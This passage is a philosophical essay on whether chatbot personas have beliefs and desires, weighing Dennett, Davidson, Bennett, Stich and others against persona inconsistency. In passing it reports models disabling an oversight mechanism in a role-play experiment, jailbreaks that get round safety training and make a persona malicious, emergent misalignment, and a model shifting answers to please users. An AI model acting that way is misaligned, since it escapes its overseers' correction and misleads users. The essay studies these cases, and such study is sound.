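Keeling and Street's Dungeons & Dragons game also shows how attributing a mind to a character can go wrong. The Ruthless Queen, played by Roberta, snaps at Cadenza the Bard whenever he speaks out of turn. Cadenza, played by Callum, answers every question with a rambling speech about the meaning of life. Callum can't observe Roberta's neurons, but he can predict the Queen's outbursts from her desire for order at court. In January, Keeling and Street concluded that the Queen had a mind of her own.

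A later version of the paper takes a different view. Callum already knows that Roberta has beliefs and desires, including a wish to keep the game going and some beliefs about what the Queen is like. These predict the Queen's behaviour as well as the Queen's own supposed desires do, so the explanation needs only two minds, not four. The two-mind account also works better when somebody slips out of character. If Cadenza began to talk about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, the Queen's psychology would be little help in predicting what came next. Roberta's psychology would be more useful, because she would probably stop the game to discuss what the rules allow.

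Keeling and Street don't say so, but this implies that even one lapse can count against a character if a rival account predicts it and the character's psychology doesn't. If no rival account predicts the lapses any better, though, even many of them may count for little.

Keeling and Street think a chatbot has no other mind behind it like Roberta's. They follow Marks and colleagues in attributing the beliefs and desires to the assistant character rather than the underlying model. But a rival explanation of the chatbot's behaviour needn't involve another mind. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's bias towards "No" predicts its mistake over 3 + 5 = 8, whereas the assistant's beliefs about arithmetic predict the correct answer. Much of what we know about personas concerns biases like this. Keeling and Street mostly compare the character's psychology with descriptions of chips and neurons, but a short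 list of habits that training tends to produce is a much stronger rival.

### The volleyball that cannot answer back

A language model can refuse a request or take a story somewhere the user didn't foresee, and the user then has to revise their idea of the character. Keeling and Street call this an error signal. They use it to answer a sceptic who compares chatbot users to Chuck, the stranded man in the 2000 film *Cast Away* who confides in a volleyball with a painted face. Chuck makes up both sides of the conversation, so nothing the ball does can show him that he has misjudged it.

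The signal is also public. If a second castaway thought Wilson was gloomy and Chuck insisted that he was cheerful, they would have nothing to settle it with. Two employees who disagreed about whether Claudius was a soft touch could read its messages, or ask for a discount and see what happened. (A novel is public too, but it can't answer a reader who asks what Frodo Baggins would do in a scene that Tolkien never wrote.)

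A lapse can help someone understand a persona by showing where their account of it is wrong, but only if the corrected account works better next time. A Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions with phrases picked at random, also gives answers that its owner didn't choose and that everyone in the room can read, but nobody gets better at guessing the next one. Keeling and Street can exclude the toy because they require the error signal to be rationally intelligible, meaning that the answers make sense as those of someone with beliefs and aims.

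The contrast with Wilson depends mostly on that requirement, which a persona can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Its answers might fit its apparent aims nine times out of ten, or only six. Keeling and Street don't say how often a character can fail before it stops being a real pattern. They also don't report an experiment showing that people predict a persona better by attributing beliefs and desires to it than by using a baseline. Their argument makes it plausible that a persona can be real despite lapses, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether a persona such as Claudius had too many.

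Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, comes closer to describing a test. Many frequent users of Claude feel they can recognise its manner in unfamiliar text. To find out whether they are recognising a real character, Loi proposes that raters judge unfamiliar responses without knowing which system wrote them. The responses should cover many tasks and omit branding and familiar phrases such as "load-bearing". The raters should agree more often than expected from a suitable baseline. The paper is theoretical and reports no such results.

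Even strong agreement among raters wouldn't be enough, because they can share a stereotype. Loi thinks a character explains something only if it also predicts new responses. Otherwise, "character" only redescribes what people have already noticed. But Loi doesn't expect every response to be typical. Claude may show little of its usual character when a task is highly constrained or a user tells it to write differently, just as a guitarist with a distinctive style may be hard to recognise in a jingle.

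### Gradual change and replacement

Some changes in a persona are too large to count as lapses. Keeling and Street think a character can survive even a large change if the change is gradual. They draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that a person's earlier and later selves can be continuous through overlapping links of memory, belief and intention, even when no link directly joins the first stage to the last. For example, an adult who has forgotten a childhood fright may still avoid ledges because of it. Similarly, a persona that drifts over a long conversation can remain one character if each stage grows out of the one before.

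A sudden radical change may instead replace one character with another. Keeling and Street are thinking of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. After a jailbreak, a persona that has been polite and careful for an hour may become malicious within a reply or two.

Beckmann and Butlin find this harder to decide. They discuss Phineas Gage, a railroad worker who was responsible and mild-mannered until an iron rod passed through his frontal lobe. Afterwards he was impulsive and irreverent. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but we normally think of him as one man who changed. Gage kept his memories, and a persona that emerges halfway through a conversation similarly has access to everything earlier in it, including what the previous persona was planning. Yet the two personas' values may be incompatible, and both are easier to predict if we attribute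 a separate, coherent set of values to each.

Someone predicting a persona's behavior often doesn't need to decide whether a jailbreak changes the character or replaces it. Either way, they should expect the persona to keep using the facts the user has told it and to stop refusing harmful requests. They do need to notice the change and work out which of the old traits survived.

If one character can replace another, someone could defend any account of a persona by claiming a new character after each failed prediction. The compression criterion limits this, because a new character that lasts for one nasty reply takes longer to describe than an exception.

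### The pirate who never slips

Keeling and Street accept that some characters don't need the intentional stance. If someone only tells a model "You are a pirate", the design stance may predict its replies just as well. Someone who knows about the instruction would expect the model's usual answers with some "arr" and "matey" added. The persona might keep this up for hundreds of replies without a slip. But a user who believed it wanted plunder and despised the law would expect bad tax advice, and would probably get sound advice in pirate slang.

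Perfect consistency alone doesn't give us a reason to attribute beliefs and desires to a persona, any more than it does for Dennett's lectern. We have a reason when the attribution improves our predictions, which it can do even for a much less consistent persona. Suppose a persona acts on its professed dislike of debt in only 75% of threads, but a generic description of AI assistants would predict just 60% of its answers. Attributing the dislike to the persona makes our predictions 15 percentage points more accurate, even though it will often contradict itself from one thread to the next.

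Experiments suggest that many roles are as superficial as the pirate. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) got models to play historical figures through prompting, examples and further training on the role. The models answered in character, but a measure of what they represented internally as true hardly changed. Deeper character training changed this measure more, most clearly in the larger model. The broadest shifts came from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in general.

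These measurements don't show directly which account predicts best. A model playing Darwin may say what Darwin would have said, regardless of what it represents as true. The accounts can be told apart when the role and the assistant would act differently. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Berczi and Kim on Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, but a model in which the researchers have induced the character more deeply does not. To predict the refusal, one has to think about what the assistant wants, just as Callum has to think about Roberta when the game breaks down.

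The pirate may be a similar case. "A helpful assistant pretending to be a pirate" also predicts sound tax advice, and it attributes a desire to help and an intention to pretend. This description could be more useful than the bare instruction to talk like a pirate if, for example, a user mentioned chest pains. Someone who thought the persona wanted to help would expect it to drop the accent and tell the user to call an ambulance, which the instruction alone gives no reason to expect.

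## The view that beliefs and goals require coherence

When we compare competing descriptions of the pirate, we assume that we can say what a persona believes and wants. Some philosophers think that enough incoherence makes this impossible. On their view, if a persona contradicts itself too often, we have no evidence that it has one belief rather than another, so we cannot predict it from its beliefs.

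### Why contradictions undermine the evidence

In Dennett's frames, a dot of the wrong colour doesn't affect the evidence from the other 899 dots. Beliefs are different because nobody observes them directly. Standing under a tree suggests that a man believes it is raining, but only if we assume he wants to stay dry. It suggests that he wants to stay dry only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. We can ask him, but his answer helps only if he wants to tell us the truth. Dennett thought we escape this circle because people mostly believe what they should, given their circumstances, and mostly believe what they say. If these regularities failed too often, every piece of evidence would depend on others that were just as doubtful.

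The American philosopher Donald Davidson took this further by asking how we could interpret a speaker from scratch. Suppose a ketch, which looks much like a yawl, sails past and your companion admires the "handsome yawl". He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use "yawl" to mean a ketch. To choose, you have to assume that most of his beliefs are true and consistent. Davidson called this assumption charity, though he thought interpreters had to make it. He argued that if we couldn't find a speaker largely consistent and correct by our own standards, we would have no reason to think that the speaker had beliefs or was saying anything.

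Davidson also thought that a belief gets its content from the beliefs around it. He wondered whether ancient people who called the earth flat were thinking about the earth at all, if they shared almost none of our other beliefs about it. Personas learned their words from human writing, so we can usually tell what they mean by a word like "refund". But that doesn't tell us which of two conflicting statements a persona believes.

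Contradictory beliefs cause a further problem for a predictor who assumes perfect reasoning. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If a freezer works, then it works or it is snowing in Cairo. If the freezer doesn't work either, it must be snowing in Cairo. A perfect reasoner who held both beliefs about the freezer would therefore believe everything, so the predictor couldn't rule out any action.

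When people contradict themselves, we can insist that they are rational and refuse to take their word, or take their word and attribute irrational beliefs to them. Dennett found neither option stable and concluded in 1971 that there was "no coherent Intentional description of such an impasse". He also opposed setting an allowed level of error. He imagined a population of poor chess players who make an average of three illegal moves a game without noticing. We wouldn't say they play a different game in which three illegal moves are allowed. To predict what they actually do, we would stop talking about chess moves and study their habits of pushing pieces around a board. By the same reasoning, a rule that believers may contradict themselves in up to 10% of their answers would confuse the standard for belief with how well people meet it.

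Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett compared these cases to a partly melted amplifier whose wiring nobody can diagram correctly. He thought there might be no fact about exactly which beliefs a self-contradictory person has. But this can apply to only some of the person's beliefs. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits were birds, and swore when he heard that they weren't. Dennett doubted that anyone could really believe rabbits were birds without some special explanation. Still, we can easily say that the man believed he had made a bet, thought a biologist would know the answer and wanted to win.

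Davidson, too, allowed for irrationality. In one example, a man throws a branch off a park path and into a hedge so that nobody will trip over it. On the tram home, he worries that it may be sticking out of the hedge, so he goes back and returns it to the path. We can recognise this as irrational only because we understand so much else about him. Davidson suggested that a mind can have partly separate compartments, so that someone can believe one thing and also believe its opposite, but he denied that anyone could combine the two into a single contradictory belief.

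### Bennett's demand for unity

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Bennett (1993) proposed that we should attribute beliefs and desires only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. This condition concerns variety more than consistency. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The chemical explains everything it does, so there is no reason to say that it wants food. Now suppose another animal finds food in many ways, responding to different sights and smells. These episodes have in common only that each action was likely to bring the animal food.

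The condition allows for mistakes. Bennett compares the animal's situation with similar ones in which food was available, and asks whether its action would have worked there. An animal that snaps at a piece of bark because it looks like a fly may still be trying to eat. Bennett holds that attributing beliefs and desires can be more or less justified, but that for some things, including thermostats, it is not justified at all.

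This condition helps us work out what Claudius wanted. A desire for profit could explain its search for Dutch chocolate milk, but not the discounts or the free tungsten cube. A desire to please customers could explain all three. But so could the simpler rule that Claudius grants requests, which resembles the sea creature's response to the chemical. To justify attributing the desire to please to Claudius, we would need cases that the rule doesn't cover. For example, Claudius might offer an unhappy customer a replacement without being asked, or refuse to sell someone a gift that it knew the recipient would hate.

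Whether a persona meets Bennett's condition therefore depends less on how often it errs than on how wide a range of its behavior an attributed belief or desire explains. Perfect responses to one kind of prompt may not be enough, while a persona that pursues the same aim in many ways may meet the condition despite some mistakes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, the philosopher Stich (2011) objects that we explain ordinary mistakes by beliefs all the time. Dennett had said that when someone does something unexpected, we first suspect that they lacked information or wanted something else. But when a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't good at sums. An astronaut might also send a spacecraft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see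 through the window. If only ideal reasoners had beliefs, we couldn't explain such mistakes by beliefs.

Dennett replied to Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents and the boy gives 11 cents change from a quarter. If we point out the error, we expect him to look surprised, apologise and hand over two more cents, because we assume that he believed he gave the right change and that he wants to be honest. It is harder to say which false belief produced the mistake. He might have thought that 25 minus 12 was 11, or that he had handed over 13 cents, and Dennett thought there might be no answer as to which. His reply protects the rationality assumption only by making it much weaker, because the assumption now allows any error that leaves the surrounding beliefs in place.

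Stich argued that we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal. When we say that someone believes the freezer works, we mean that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely, "The freezer works." This explains why some mistakes bother us more than others. Stich imagines Otto, who has memorised the instruction to evacuate a factory when a red light flashes. Otto sees the light flash, but it never occurs to him to order an evacuation. We would suspect a hidden motive, because we can't imagine making that mistake ourselves.

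If Stich is right, the kind of lapse matters as well as the number. Many shopkeepers might drift back into giving discounts after promising to stop, but few people would work out that 3 + 5 is 8 and then begin their answer by denying it, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. One error like that could cast more doubt on what a persona believes than ten ordinary lapses would.

However, an error can be strange and still easy to predict, like Haiku's habitual "No". Dennett accepted that we also learn rules about people's lapses, for example that an opponent will forget about your knight once you move your queen. In a passage that Stich quotes, he added that if these rules were given rigorous support, they would become predictions from the design or physical stance. They would still help the predictor, but their successes would no longer count as successes of the intentional stance.

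### How little rationality is enough

Experiments show that people often fall short of perfect reasoning. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, describe the psychologist Peter Wason's card task. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, B, 1 and 2. Participants have to test the rule that a card with an A has a 1 on the other side. They need to turn over the A and the 2, because an A paired with a 2 would break the rule. Most leave the 2 alone, and many turn over the 1, which can't break the rule. In another experiment, most people judged that a woman with a history of political activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

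Smithies and colleagues think these results refute only the claim that believers must be perfectly rational, which hardly anyone defends. The same research finds that people reason well in a fairly wide range of cases. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out that believers must meet some lower standard.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed such a standard in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*. He pointed out that no physical system could check all its beliefs for consistency by brute force, because n independent statements have 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. Cherniak calculated that a computer running since the Big Bang could not have finished checking 138 statements, even if it checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. He argued that a believer needs to draw only some of the appropriate conclusions, remove some of its contradictions and perform some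 of the actions that make sense given its beliefs and desires.

The word "some" in Cherniak's conditions is vague, and a system that acted at random would occasionally meet them by luck. But the conditions suggest a useful test, which is whether pointing out a contradiction to a persona makes it more likely to resolve the conflict and act accordingly. If it apologises every time but its later actions never change, the apologies are no evidence that it has removed any contradiction.

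The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues that we don't need even a minimum of this kind. People with Capgras delusion may insist, against overwhelming evidence, that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife. Knowing this can help a nurse anticipate that a patient won't let his wife into the room. Some patients never look for the missing spouse or call the police, so some philosophers deny that they really believe what they say. Bortolotti replies that ordinary beliefs also often fail to respond to evidence or guide action. She thinks we need to find behaviour intelligible, but that this is a flexible guide to interpretation and doesn't require rationality.

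Her argument is persuasive about individual beliefs but less damaging to Davidson's claim about a person's beliefs as a whole. The nurse can use the delusion to predict what the patient will do because the patient also has many ordinary beliefs about doors, visitors and what impostors might do. A persona with a few bizarre beliefs could be predictable in the same way, but the example gives little support to attributing beliefs to a persona that is bizarre about everything.

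Smithies and colleagues argue that real irrationality shades into more extreme forms that we can imagine, so there is no point at which belief becomes impossible. They think we understand belief partly from the inside, as a feeling of conviction. This may be right about what belief is, but it doesn't help us predict what a persona will do. Nobody knows whether personas feel conviction, and even if they do, we couldn't use a persona's beliefs to predict its conduct if the two had no orderly connection.

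### A freezer that works and doesn't

Suppose a persona that runs an office shop tells Ana in the morning that the freezer works. At noon it tells Ben that the freezer is broken, although it has received no new information. In the afternoon it orders forty tubs of ice cream to keep in the freezer, as if it worked.

The order is evidence that the persona believes the freezer works, but only if we can assume that the persona wants to sell the ice cream and knows that it melts. A persona that wanted to waste money might place the same order while believing the freezer was broken.

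| View | Attributions that survive | Evidence that would threaten them |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | It knows about freezers and ice cream. It probably believes this freezer works, though there may be no fact of the matter. | Later actions that make as much sense if the freezer is broken |
| Davidson | It may hold both beliefs, kept apart, if most of its other beliefs make sense. | Similar conflicts about cold, electricity and food, which would make it unclear what its beliefs were about |
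| Bennett | It believes the freezer works, if this also explains varied actions such as stocking frozen pizza. | A simple rule, such as reordering whatever has sold out, that explains the purchases equally well |
| Stich | It believes the freezer works and made a familiar kind of slip with Ben. | Its saying both things in one sentence and seeing no problem |
| Cherniak | It may hold both beliefs for now. | A failure ever to resolve such conflicts |
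| Bortolotti | It may hold both, if we can make sense of its answer to Ben. | Behaviour that neither belief makes intelligible |

The views differ most about the denial, and treating it as a sign of a second belief does little to help predict what the persona will do. If Ben asks for ice cream the next day, someone who thinks the persona believes only that the freezer works will expect it to sell him a tub. Someone who credits it with both beliefs can't say what it will do without knowing which belief it will act on. A further rule might settle this, for example that the persona agrees with any customer who suspects a fault but ignores what it told them when it places orders. Such a rule could be used to predict both the denial and the order, but it describes the persona's habits and doesn't require the belief that the freezer is broken.

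### How often people repeat their own answers

How much consistency we should demand of a persona depends partly on how consistent people are. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, describes a study in which about 1,000 Americans answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. On average, about 81% of their second answers matched their first.

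*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) notes that the 85% figure from this research compares simulated participants with the real participants' own consistency. Park's team used interviews to build a simulation of each person. The simulations matched about 69% of that person's answers, which is about 85% of the 81% human repeat rate. The 85% figure is easy to mistake for the repeat rate itself.

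If every mismatch were random, the 19% of answers that changed would imply that people depart from their usual answer about one time in ten, since the lapse could be in either of the two answers. So most people would fail the test if we required a persona to repeat itself 95% of the time before attributing opinions to it.

The comparison is only approximate, however. Some participants will have changed their minds in two weeks, and others may have moved between neighbouring options, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". People can also remember their earlier answers, whereas a persona in a fresh thread usually can't. And 81% is an average for survey questions, many of them about attitudes, and we would expect people to be much more consistent about facts such as whether they own a car.

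People can also repeat their answers without being coherent. Someone could say in both surveys that the government should cut overall spending and that it should spend more on every programme. Their repeat rate would be perfect, and a predictor could anticipate all of their answers, but it would struggle to identify what they wanted the government to do. Test-retest data therefore show how much random variation we tolerate in people, but not how much contradiction.

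### Four standards for beliefs inside a model

Researchers usually look for beliefs in a model's internal workings with a probe, a small program trained to estimate from the model's internal numbers whether the model treats a statement as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for calling what the probe finds belief-like.

- **Accuracy:** it should usually be right about things the model has had a good chance to learn.
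- **Coherence:** its values for related statements should fit together. If it gives "the freezer works" a probability of 80%, it should give "the freezer doesn't work" 20%.
- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it in producing its output, so that altering it changes what the model says or does.

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on experiments showing that criteria can mislead when used alone. A fairy tale can be coherent without being true, and a probe that detected what most people would say could be accurate about many subjects without revealing what the model relied on. Uniformity resembles Bennett's condition in that both favour one explanation that covers many cases over a separate one for each.

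They describe the standards as adequacy conditions, which suggests a threshold, but they don't give a number for it. In practice the standards work better as a scale. Probabilities of 80% for a statement and 30% for its denial add up to 110%, which is incoherent, but far less so than 95% for each. The use standard comes closest to a strict minimum for someone predicting the output, because a representation that has no effect on the output can't help to explain it.

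A good probe could help explain the persona's conflicting claims about the freezer. If the probe gave a high probability in both conversations that the freezer worked, the denial to Ben would look like a slip or a falsehood. If the probability fell sharply when Ben asked, we would have more reason to think the persona's belief had changed. But a probe may measure what the model treats as true rather than what the persona believes, and the two may differ when a model plays a role, as Sturgeon and colleagues' historical figures suggest. If the probability stayed high when Ben asked, the persona might still have believed the freezer worked, or the model might have been playing a shopkeeper who didn't believe it.

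## The view that instability leaves no single agent, and two replies

The persona in the freezer example contradicted itself about one fact, but it ran the same shop all day. A deeper worry is that a language model changes so much from prompt to prompt that there is no single agent to hold beliefs about the freezer. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) call this instability "potentially the most serious threat" to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. They are otherwise fairly sympathetic to such attributions, arguing that the models represent the world internally and rejecting the objection that the models only repeat what they have memorised.

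### When a few words change the goal

The argument begins with an account of desire that Goldstein and Levinstein quote from the philosopher Stalnaker. On this account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A woman who wants to catch a train may run, hail a taxi or ask a friend for a lift, depending on what she believes about the traffic. We recognise the desire because all these actions would get her to the station.

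Suppose someone asks a model whether to take a job, and it recommends accepting. They rephrase the question slightly, keeping the facts the same, and it recommends refusing. If this happened on most subjects, the model's answers wouldn't serve any one outcome. Naming a goal wouldn't help us predict its reply to the next rephrasing, and collecting more answers might only add to the list of apparent goals.

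Goldstein and Levinstein credit the point about prompt sensitivity to Shanahan and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that we understand chatbots as playing roles. On this account, the prompt sets a scene and the model supplies what a character in that scene would say. Looking for the model's own goal in its answers would be like trying to work out an actor's politics from all the parts they have played.

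Davidson doubted that we could interpret a speaker who was too incoherent, but this challenge arises even if each character is perfectly coherent. A model might flawlessly play a miser on Monday and a spendthrift on Tuesday. Each conversation would pass any test of consistency, but we still wouldn't know whether the model wanted to save money.

A model's answers can also depend on context for good reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments in which Mei and colleagues (2024) had versions of ChatGPT play the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer, while ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same. ChatGPT-3's change could be reasonable, because a player who has just considered which offers to refuse has a reason to expect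 others to refuse low ones. So the challenge has to rest on cases where the prompt changes in a way that wouldn't matter to any sensible goal, such as when a word is replaced with a synonym.

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software with little supervision, provide the best evidence on the other side. They break a large job into parts, write code in several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. They use many different means to reach one outcome, which is what we should look for on Stalnaker's account. But Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The user supplies the agent's goal, and each session starts without memories of the last. The third comes from the philosopher Millière, who argued in 2025 that current training methods produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Pre-training, later training, the operator's instructions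 and the user's requests all influence what the agent does, with no clear ranking among them.

The first two complications matter less for prediction than the third. We can predict what employees will do from their goals, even though those goals often come from an employer, and a man with amnesia can still want things, such as lunch. But if several sources of behaviour conflict and the wording of a message determines which one prevails, a predictor who knows all of them still won't know what happens next. Claudius seems to have been in this position. It had a prompt with instructions to make a profit, training that had made it eager to help, and customers who kept asking for discounts.

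### Testing a dog and testing a model

When we are unsure what an animal wants, we can change its situation and see what it does. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The owner can test this by acting sceptical. If the dog keeps whining, it has probably just learned a habit.

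This kind of test is harder to run on a language model, because the new situation usually reaches the model as text. The text might change what the model believes, give it a reason to mislead the researcher, or lead it to treat the situation as a story and play a part, and all three could produce the same answer. Ordinary conversation also gives us no separate actions to compare with what the model says. The owner can see that the dog plays instead of going to the toilet, but a chatbot that asserts one thing and then the opposite has only produced two pieces of text. Personas that act provide better evidence. For example, after Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, anyone could check whether it was still issuing them.

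Role play makes it risky to generalise from one scene to another. Researchers who study deception often place a model in a fictional situation that encourages it to deceive. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is following what it takes to be an instruction to play a deceiver. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to pursue a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and added that nothing else mattered. The model then found information that its developers wanted something different, and it had an opportunity to do something unethical, such as disabling an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes took the opportunity. If they were playing the single-minded character that the prompt described, the result may predict what they will do in similar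 scenes, but it is much weaker evidence of how they will respond to ordinary requests, such as help with a bus timetable.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* measures how far a role extends. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play several historical figures, using 300 in-character questions and answers for each. The personas stayed in character on 98% of questions about things like their name, birthplace and occupation. The researchers then had each persona assert something its character would have believed but that we now know is false. For Darwin, one such belief was that the luminiferous aether carries light. When they asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the personas stood by the claim only 14% of the time. When a later question depended on the claim, the personas reasoned from it about 35% of the time.

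Someone who took "Darwin" at face value could therefore predict his name almost perfectly but would usually be wrong about whether he would defend his physics. Some people would also waver if told that experts disagreed. But a more thorough kind of character training raised the two figures to 62% and 70% on the same model, so the personas' weak convictions weren't inevitable. We can infer more about behaviour outside the original scene from a role that training has made deeper, but checking that the persona gives the right name isn't enough to tell how deep the role is.

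### A separate agent in each conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to the challenge, which they think deserve further development. The first accepts that a model is unstable across conversations, but treats each conversation as a different agent. On this view, if you ask for a poem today and play chess in a new conversation tomorrow, you have met two agents. The chess agent has no interest in poetry but wants to beat you. Its moves make sense given that desire, even though the same model showed no sign of it the day before.

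Goldstein defends this view in a comment on a post by the blogger pauldfr. Goldstein and the philosopher Harvey Lederman assign beliefs and desires to individual agents, with roughly one agent per conversation. Goldstein worries that much talk of personas and role play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model.

Chalmers also ties his quasi-agents to conversations, and draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which some characters have one personality at work and another outside it. The two personalities share a body, but predicting what the worker would do at the office would require knowing which one was present. Similarly, many conversations share a model's weights but not what was said in them.

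Chalmers's notion of quasi-belief is meant to let people who disagree about what belief is use such descriptions. In a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025), he says that a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something with the belief. Some philosophers think this is all that belief is. Most disagree, according to Chalmers, but they can still accept that a system has quasi-beliefs. He considers quasi-beliefs easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment, for example, quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape and quasi-desires to travel over all of it.

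Replacing "belief" with "quasi-belief" doesn't remove the problem of instability, because a system whose behaviour fits no interpretation has no quasi-beliefs either. Chalmers accepts that inconsistency will rule out quasi-beliefs on some subjects, but he thinks current models have a large enough core of consistency to support many of them.

His account of threads explains what holds one of these quasi-agents together. A single conversation may run on many machines, so the agent can't be any one of them. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* illustrates the next option, a virtual instance, with an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may store and display the cart, but the customer can still add a book and find it there later. The cart is a virtual object that is real even though no single machine contains it. We could similarly think of the agent as a virtual instance of one model,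 running on whichever machines are available.

A service can switch models during a conversation without seeming to end the agent, so Chalmers uses a relation between successive instances. One instance is the successor of another if it receives the earlier one's conversation history as context. A thread is a series of instances linked by this relation, which works roughly like memory.

Someone predicting a persona's behavior can use this method without accepting any theory of what the agent is. They can apply the intentional stance to one conversation at a time, using only what has happened in that conversation, and leave open whether anything lasts beyond it.

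But threads don't guarantee stable beliefs. Congdon points out that a user can instantly invert a model's quasi-beliefs by telling it to act as a villain, and thinks a belief that one prompt can invert is better described as a prediction from context than as a psychological state. A user can also tell the model to behave like a Python interpreter and output only code. The thread continues, because the history still passes from one step to the next, but there is no longer a conversational partner.

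The villain is less of a problem for prediction than Congdon suggests. If the instruction is visible, a predictor can add "turns villainous when asked to" to the description, which is only slightly longer than a note of where a persona reverses its answers. The interpreter is a more awkward case because it shows that the boundaries of threads and personas don't always coincide. One thread can contain two personas, and what looks like the same persona can appear in two threads, as when someone opens a new chat with the same assistant and finds its manner unchanged.

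Congdon would divide threads much further, into single fragments of text, each produced by the preceding text and the weights used at that moment. In support, Congdon imagines GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet taking turns, fragment by fragment, and expects the result to still be coherent. If so, a predictor has a reason not to divide the text so finely, because a single description that holds across hundreds of switches is much more useful than hundreds of descriptions that each cover part of a word.

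### What it costs to split a persona

Goldstein and Lederman's own view suggests a way to decide how many agents to count. They hold that a belief or desire is real if and only if the best account of behaviour includes it. Goldstein compares this to geology, where tectonic plates count as real because they help to explain what geologists observe. A theory with a new agent in every conversation may fit the behaviour more closely, but it requires specifying much more. We can use the code-length formula used for Dennett's frames to judge when the closer fit justifies the added detail.

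Suppose we have records of twenty threads, each containing n yes-or-no answers. One 40-bit description of a persona covers all of them but gets 25% of the answers wrong. Alternatively, we can write a separate 40-bit description for each thread and get only 10% wrong. The twenty descriptions take 800 bits to state, which is 760 more than the shared one. In return, the cost of each answer falls from 0.811 bits to 0.469. The totals are equal when

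40 + 20n × 0.811 = 800 + 20n × 0.469

which gives n ≈ 111. Until each thread has more than 111 answers, the single description is shorter, even though it is wrong two and a half times as often.

We could also compromise by keeping the shared description and adding a 10-bit amendment for each thread, such as a note that this persona is playing chess. If the amendments also bring the errors down to 10%, the totals are as follows.

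| Answers in each thread | Bit map | One shared description | Twenty separate descriptions | Shared description with amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 202 | 894 | 334 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 851 | 1,269 | 709 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,663 | 1,738 | 1,178 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 3,285 | 2,676 | 2,116 |

With ten answers per thread, none of the descriptions is shorter than the bit map. The shared description becomes shorter at eleven answers per thread, and the separate ones at seventy-six. Between those points, someone who assumes a new agent for every thread will find no real pattern in the records, but someone who pools them will. The amended description becomes shorter than the simple shared one at thirty answers per thread.

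The figure of 111 depends heavily on how much splitting improves the fit. If separate descriptions lowered the errors only from 25% to 20%, each thread would need more than 425 answers to make its own description worthwhile. Many conversations are much shorter than that, but a long coding session may contain thousands of choices, which could easily justify a detailed description of its own.

Amendments are useful only if the threads have something in common. Congdon grants that some preferences persist across a model's conversations, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, but considers them rather sparse for now. A predictor could include these preferences in the shared description, along with habits such as giving in to customers, and use the amendments for the chess or poetry.

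The prompt often already contains the amendment. Someone who can read "Play chess against me, and try to win" needs few extra bits to learn what the persona is supposed to want. The first reply therefore needs less extra information, but the baseline is also stronger, as it was with the pirate. Attributing a desire to win has to improve predictions beyond what the instruction alone allows, and in chess it can, because it rules out most of the legal moves.

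### One aim behind the changes

In the second reply, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the model's shifting answers might all serve one steady goal, such as pleasing the user. If so, the model would be stable in the way that matters for being a single agent. Similarly, a man who wants everyone to like him may praise the mayor to her supporters and mock her to her opponents. His remarks conflict, but we can predict both once we know what he wants and whom he is talking to.

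Someone who gives this reply is in the position of Brown, who found a regularity in what Jones treated as noise. Attributing the aim to the model could save many bits, because the predictor states it once and applies it to every thread. The reply also separates the model's answers from its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that unstable answers would then be evidence that the model is lying, rather than that it has no beliefs.

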